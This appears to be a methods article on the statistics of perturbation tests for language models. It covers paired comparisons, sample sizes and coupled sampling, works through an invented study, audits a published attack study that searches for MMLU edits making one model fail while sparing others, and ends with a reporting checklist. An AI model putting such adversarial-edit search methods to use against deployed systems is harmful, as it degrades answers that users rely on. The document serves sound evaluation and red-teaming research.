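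Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. In an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, the models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result. Pairing the answers by problem or averaging over many answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Prediction noise was larger than data noise in most of Wang's comparisons between models, but the balance depends on the settings. On a code-reasoning benchmark, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2.

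To generalize to other questions of the same kind, a tester should treat each item as one independent unit, however many times it is asked. Suppose a tester asks 50 items 20 times each in the original and perturbed versions, which gives 1,000 answers per version. The model always gets 40 of the original items right and the other 10 wrong. The perturbation makes 4 of the 40 always wrong and 1 of the 10 always right, so the number of correct answers falls from 800 to 740. A test that treats all the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.001. But only five items changed, and the exact McNemar test on the items gives 0.38. The drop is certain for these 50 items but is hardly any evidence of a drop on others. The tester should average the answers to each item within each version, then compare the versions with a paired t-test or a bootstrap over items.

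Pooling results over several models raises the same problem. On planning problems, Vaccarino and colleagues found that asking models to review their own problem descriptions broke 254 correct ones and fixed 159. If these were 413 independent flips, McNemar's statistic would be 21.4, far above the threshold of 3.84. But the 2,400 comparisons cover only 300 problems, so each problem appears eight times. If all eight results for each problem agreed, there would be only about 52 independent flips, 32 broken and 20 fixed, with a p-value of 0.13. The strength of the evidence lies between these extremes. Vaccarino and colleagues report significance for each model separately, which avoids part of the problem.

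Even separate questions may not be fully independent if they share a text or a subject. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, even with 12,032 questions, could not reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten. Allowing for similar results on questions from the same subject raised the number to six. A tester with several questions per passage, or several rewordings of one question, should resample whole groups.

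### How many items a test needs

Before the test, the tester should choose the smallest effect worth detecting and work out how many items that takes. Let h be the expected share of items with a harmful flip and r the share with a repairing flip. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the formula that Kotawala uses for paired answers becomes

n = 7.85 × [h + r − (h − r)²] / (h − r)²

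where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% threshold and the 80% chance. For a drop of 5 percentage points, the answer depends heavily on how many flips cancel out:

| Harmful flips | Repairing flips | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 212 |
| 10% | 5% | 463 |
| 19% | 14% | 1,028 |

The last row corresponds to Kotawala's example, which compares accuracies of 65% and 60%. Smaller effects require many more items: detecting a 2-point drop when 15% of answers flip takes about 2,900. Half of the disagreement between reruns of the unchanged items is a rough estimate of r.

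The same formula works for comparing an attack with a control, where h is the share of items that fail only under the attack and r is the share that fail only under the control. In the comparison with the random search, h was 10% and r was 7%. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,475 items, so a test with 300 was unlikely to detect it.

Kotawala also warns about an easy mistake when using common sample-size calculators. Several of them, including G*Power, return the number of items per group for two independent groups. Users may then multiply this number by 1 minus the correlation between the paired answers to allow for the pairing. In the example that requires 1,028 items, this gives 515, about half the required number, which leaves the test with only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

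### Using the same random numbers for both versions

Testers who run the model themselves can also remove much of the sampling noise by using the same random numbers when the model answers the original and the changed prompt. Yang and colleagues mention several recent papers on this method, called coupled sampling, including *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026).

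Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model answers correctly if the number is below p for the original input or below q for the perturbed one. If p and q are both 0.7 and the draws are separate, the first answer is correct and the second wrong 21% of the time. With a shared draw, this never happens, because both answers are correct below 0.7 and wrong above it. If the perturbation lowers q to 0.65, a shared draw produces different answers only when it falls between 0.65 and 0.7, and every such flip is harmful. If every item in a benchmark behaves this way, the sample-size formula gives about 1,370 items with separate draws and about 150 with shared ones.

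This differs from fixing one seed for the whole test, because each pair of answers still gets its own new random numbers. It reduces noise most when the model gives a letter straight away. If the model writes out its reasoning, the two texts soon diverge, so the shared numbers apply to different words and some of the noise returns.

Coupled sampling still needs a control, because a harmless paraphrase can move p from 0.7 to 0.65 just as an attack can, and shared random numbers make both shifts easier to see. Yang and colleagues therefore describe coupled sampling and their paraphrase control as complementary.

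## A complete measurement, from plan to report

In this invented study, a tester wants to know whether a method of rewording questions lowers a model's accuracy on 200 MMLU items by more than harmless rewording does. The study has three arms: the original items, a matched control and the perturbed items. The model answers every item ten times in each arm, which makes 6,000 answers.

### The plan and the search

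Before the first run, the tester writes down the claim, the main comparison (perturbed arm against control), the parser and the rule that garbled output counts as incorrect. Based on a pilot, the tester expects the difference between these two arms to have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across items. With 200 items, the study then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points. Detecting smaller differences with the same probability requires more items.

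The attack then searches through up to ten rewordings of every item, including those the model gets wrong, and keeps the first one that the model answers incorrectly, or the tenth if the model gets them all right. The tester searches harmless paraphrases of the same size by the same rule. Someone who knows the subject then checks both chosen versions against the answer key. The tester drops items that fail from all three arms, which leaves 200, and does not use the answers from the search in the rest of the measurement.

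For the fresh runs, the tester draws ten sets of solved examples and places each set before all 200 items in all three versions, so that a lucky set helps every version equally. The tester sends the requests in mixed order. Yang and colleagues have released a Python package, cfprompt, that compares an edit with its control.

Collecting ten answers per item is worthwhile even at temperature zero, because a single rerun is a poor guide to the noise. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, started the same model three times at temperature zero and graded 3,380 answers from each run. One pair of runs disagreed on 25 grades and another on 62. When Rane used the pair that disagreed least to estimate the noise, an automatic check rejected the remaining run, although nothing in the setup had changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, measured the noise by evaluating 500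 unchanged cases twice at temperature zero. This is much better than assuming there is no noise, but a single pair of runs can happen to disagree unusually rarely or unusually often.

Testers who run their own model at temperature zero may be able to remove this noise. Rane switched on routines that make the arithmetic independent of the batch, and all five reference runs produced identical text, including two with the requests in a different order. The model ran about 4% slower.

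### The result

| Arm | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy | Garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,620 | 81.0% | 20 |
| Matched control | 1,578 | 78.9% | 24 |
| Perturbed | 1,424 | 71.2% | 34 |

Accuracy in the perturbed arm is 9.8 points below the original and 7.7 points below the control. A user would notice the 9.8-point drop. The control uses equally large but harmless rewordings found with the same number of tries, so the 7.7-point gap is the loss beyond what such rewordings cause. Garbled output explains very little of this gap, which only shrinks to 7.4 points when those answers are left out.

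To find out how precise the 7.7 is, the tester calculates a difference for each item. If the model answers the spoon item correctly in 8 of 10 control runs and 5 of 10 perturbed runs, the difference is 30 points. The 200 differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, so

standard error = 30 / √200 = 2.1 points

95% interval = 7.7 ± 1.96 × 2.12 = about 3.5 to 11.9 points

The interval excludes zero. With a similar spread, the 2.1-point gap between the original and the control would have an interval from about −2 to 6, so the study can't establish whether the harmless paraphrases hurt the model's performance.

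The tester also calculates the gap separately for each set of solved examples. In this study the ten gaps lie between 3.5 and 12 points, which is about the spread that sampling alone would produce. This check is needed because the interval doesn't show how much the gap varies between sets. If one set had a gap of 77 points and the other nine had none, the average would still be 7.7, and the interval would be even narrower because nearly all items would lose about the same amount.

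### Claims about the benchmark and about single items

The tester may claim that the method lowers this model's accuracy on questions like these by 3.5 to 11.9 points more than harmless rewording does. The claim covers one model version, one set of instructions and a search of up to ten tries.

A claim about only these 200 items can be more precise, because it excludes data noise. Suppose run-to-run noise alone has a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with the total of 30. Standard deviations combine as squares, so real differences between items have a standard deviation of 27 points. The standard error falls to 13 / √200 = 0.9 points, and the interval narrows to between 5.9 and 9.5. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for accuracy. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for the questions in the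 test and "generalized accuracy" for the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

Two equally difficult tasks can have different balances between the two kinds of noise. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. Collecting more answers per question would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

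The average drop of 7.7 points also doesn't describe a typical item. If 35 items lost 60 points, 9 gained 60 and the other 156 stayed the same, the average and standard deviation would be about what the tester found. But the tester couldn't tell which 35 items had become harder. On the spoon item, the fall from 8 correct answers to 5 has a p-value of 0.35 in Fisher's exact test. After a Bonferroni correction for 200 items, even an item whose chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 30% would reach significance only about 6% of the time, so the test would identify roughly 2 of the 35. The tester may report those two as items that the rewording makes harder. Other items with large drops are candidates for more fresh runs.

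### When the results look different

The same design can produce quite different results, and many of them point to a particular cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A large drop during the search vanishes on fresh runs | The search kept answers that were wrong by chance | Report the fresh runs |
| The perturbed arm falls no further than the control | Any rewording of that size does the same damage | Claim general fragility, not a clever choice of words |
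| Most of the lost answers are garbled | The model changed its format, refused or hit the output limit | Read the replies and rerun with a longer limit |
| The drop appears with only one set of solved examples | The examples favour one letter, or the new wording clashes with their format | Draw new sets with the answer letters spread evenly |
| Many answers change but accuracy hardly does | Near-ties flip in both directions | Compare the flip rate with the control's |
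| The drop appears only in requests from one period | The provider changed the model or its settings | Repeat all three arms |

The meaning of the second pattern depends on the interval for the difference between attack and control. If it runs from −2 to 2 points, the attack has at most a small advantage over ordinary rewording. If it runs from −10 to 10, the study was too small to rule out a larger one.

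### An audit of the selective attacks on MMLU

In October 2025, Dubrovsky and colleagues claimed that an edit can harm one chosen model and largely spare others. Their study makes a good test case because this claim is unusually strong. They used the 285 questions in MMLU's development split, five from each of 57 subjects. Each model produced one token at temperature zero, and an answer without a letter counted as wrong. They stopped searching for an edit as soon as the target model answered incorrectly. They called an attack selective if the target's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points more than the other models' did.

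They used two standard attacks. BAE replaces words, and DeepWordBug changes single characters. Without any condition to protect the other models, the results were:

| Target | Attack | Target's accuracy | Change in the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | BAE | 59% to 47% | −6 and −5 points |
| Qwen2-7B | BAE | 74% to 52% | −8 and −9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BAE | 69% to 53% | −6 and −5 points |
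| Mistral-7B | DeepWordBug | 59% to 47% | −2 and −4 points |
| Qwen2-7B | DeepWordBug | 74% to 59% | −4 and −5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepWordBug | 69% to 61% | −1 and 0 points |

A search that stops at the first wrong answer doesn't need to change items the target already gets wrong. If the program left those items unchanged, none of the target's answers could flip from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy from 74% to 52% then means an attack success rate of about 30% (63 of 211), the lowest value the two accuracies allow.

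In the second version, the search accepted an edit only if the two other models still answered correctly. When BAE targeted Mistral-7B, that model's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2 points. In a comparison of models from one family, this condition reduced Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy loss under BAE from 17 points to 10, and the 3B model gained 1 point instead of losing 8.

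Several other results in this version are unusable as printed because they cover only college chemistry questions, but the table subtracts them from the accuracy on all 285 items. For example, Llama-3.1-8B seems to lose 29 points when Qwen2-7B is the target of BAE, because the table compares 40% in chemistry with 69% overall. The model may be worse at chemistry even without the edits. We can't tell how much of the 29 points the edits caused without its accuracy on the unedited chemistry questions.

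The design rules out some explanations. Temperature zero removes random sampling, and the effect of rounding is far too small. Rane's tests included 1,140 MMLU questions and seven server settings that in theory leave the output unchanged. None of these settings altered the grade on more than 0.41% of the questions, or about 1 item in 285. Storing some of the model's numbers with only eight bits altered the grade on about 2.6%, or 7 items in 285. By comparison, Qwen2-7B lost 63 of 285. Rane used a different model and let it write out its answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

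The other models also act as a partial check on the answer key. If an edit ruined a question, all three models would probably do worse on it, and in the second version the search would usually reject the edit. This check could fail because the models may have memorised some of the published questions.

Replies without an answer letter are a more serious worry. Dubrovsky and colleagues list a change from "Answer:" to "note" among the kinds of edits that did damage. "Answer:" prompts the model to give a letter. Without it, the model might well begin a sentence, which would be marked wrong under the one-token limit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar problem in an ordinary test. Its MMLU results are missing from one figure because a short answer limit cut off replies from Google's Gemma models that began with prose. For the selective attacks, counting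 the replies without a letter before and after the edits would show how much this matters.

The design also has no random search. In the runs by Rane, the tenth of answers with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens accounted for 70% of the changed grades. A search that keeps trying edits will find such fragile items even if its word choices aren't clever, and this selection alone can exceed the threshold of 0.10. In the earlier invented example at temperature zero, up to ten harmless edits per item made 13 of 100 items wrong. A second model with different near-ties would lose about as many items as it gained from the same edits. The two models' drops in accuracy would then differ by around 13 points, and the design would count the edits as a selective attack even though they had no special power over the first model.

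The study has something close to a control in a separate experiment with paraphrases. Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a language model to write paraphrases that mislead Qwen2.5-7B. Its paraphrases after the last round of training cut Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 71%, while those it wrote before training cut it to 75%. Ordinary paraphrasing therefore accounts for 6 of the 10 points and the training for 4. Missing letters can't explain the drop, because in this experiment the program picked the most probable of the four letters. The 10-point drop is good evidence that paraphrases can hurt the model, but only the 4 points are evidence that training the paraphraser helped, and they need a significance test.

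The more recent *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* closes one of the gaps. It uses the same kind of search on the full development split and also tests models that played no part in the search. Accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points for the three targets, by at most 4 points for the models that guided the search, and by at most 10 points for the unseen models. The smaller drops among the non-target models were therefore not merely a result of the search selecting edits those models could handle.

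But this still doesn't show that the chosen words matter. When meaningless filler changes answers, it affects different questions in different models, so arbitrary edits selected against one target would also leave most of an unseen model's answers unchanged. The paper reports that the edits that harmed Qwen3.5-9B were often crude substitutions that corrupted key technical terms, while those that harmed Gemma-3-12B were more often near-synonyms and changes of casing. If a random search found the same pattern, it would reflect general weaknesses of each model rather than a strength of the attack. When an edit corrupts a technical term, someone should also check that the answer key is still correct.

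*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a language model to replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms that fit the context, without searching for swaps that cause failures. These edited questions could serve as a single-try control. The tester could also add a matched random search, then run the original, attacked and randomly edited versions of all 285 items with ten example sets and full-length replies. This would take 8,550 requests per target, not counting the search, and would answer most of the open questions.

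The evidence so far supports the claim that a search can find edits to MMLU questions on which one model fails much more often than others. That is enough to worry anyone who runs a leaderboard. The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that the attack exploits something specific to the target model, beyond the near-ties that every model has.

### What to put in the report

Readers could easily resolve most of these doubts if they had the replies and a record of the search, but there is no settled standard for what to publish. NIST wrote in its 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

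Raw answers matter because reasonable people process them differently. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight models infer the structure of a prompt. Switching between two equally defensible rules for merging repeated runs changed four of the eight rows in the results table and moved the main result by 7 percentage points. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) comes with a record for each item and model that shows whether the answer was right under each of 26 test configurations, and in how many of them the parser found no answer. Readers can recount every flip from these records, but they also need the text of the replies to try a different parser.

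The number of attempts allowed can change the conclusion about a defence as well as about an attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-ranking model before and after training to resist attacks. The training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more when the search was limited to 128 steps than when it could take 512 steps and consider more candidates at each step.

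Other researchers also need to know what counts as repeating the result. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests fixing a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average, rather than requiring identical answers. Publishing the seed helps, but *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, warns against assuming that it guarantees the same output unless the service promises this. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing models that screen research papers, asks for both the number of unusable replies and the rule for scoring them.

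A report on a changed-input test should therefore contain:

- the claim, the main comparison and the planned analysis, with the date on which the tester fixed them
- the exact model version, prompts, solved examples, sampling settings, output limit, software and dates of the runs
- every item in every version, with its key and the result of the check that the key still applies
- the full text of every reply, including those from the search, with its item, arm, example set and seed
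- the parser, the coding rules and the number of garbled outputs of each kind in each arm
- the number of attempts per item for the attack and for the control, and the rule for stopping
- harmful and repairing flips for each comparison, along with the items that stayed correct or stayed wrong
- the size of each effect with its interval, and the number of comparisons the tester tried, including those that found nothing
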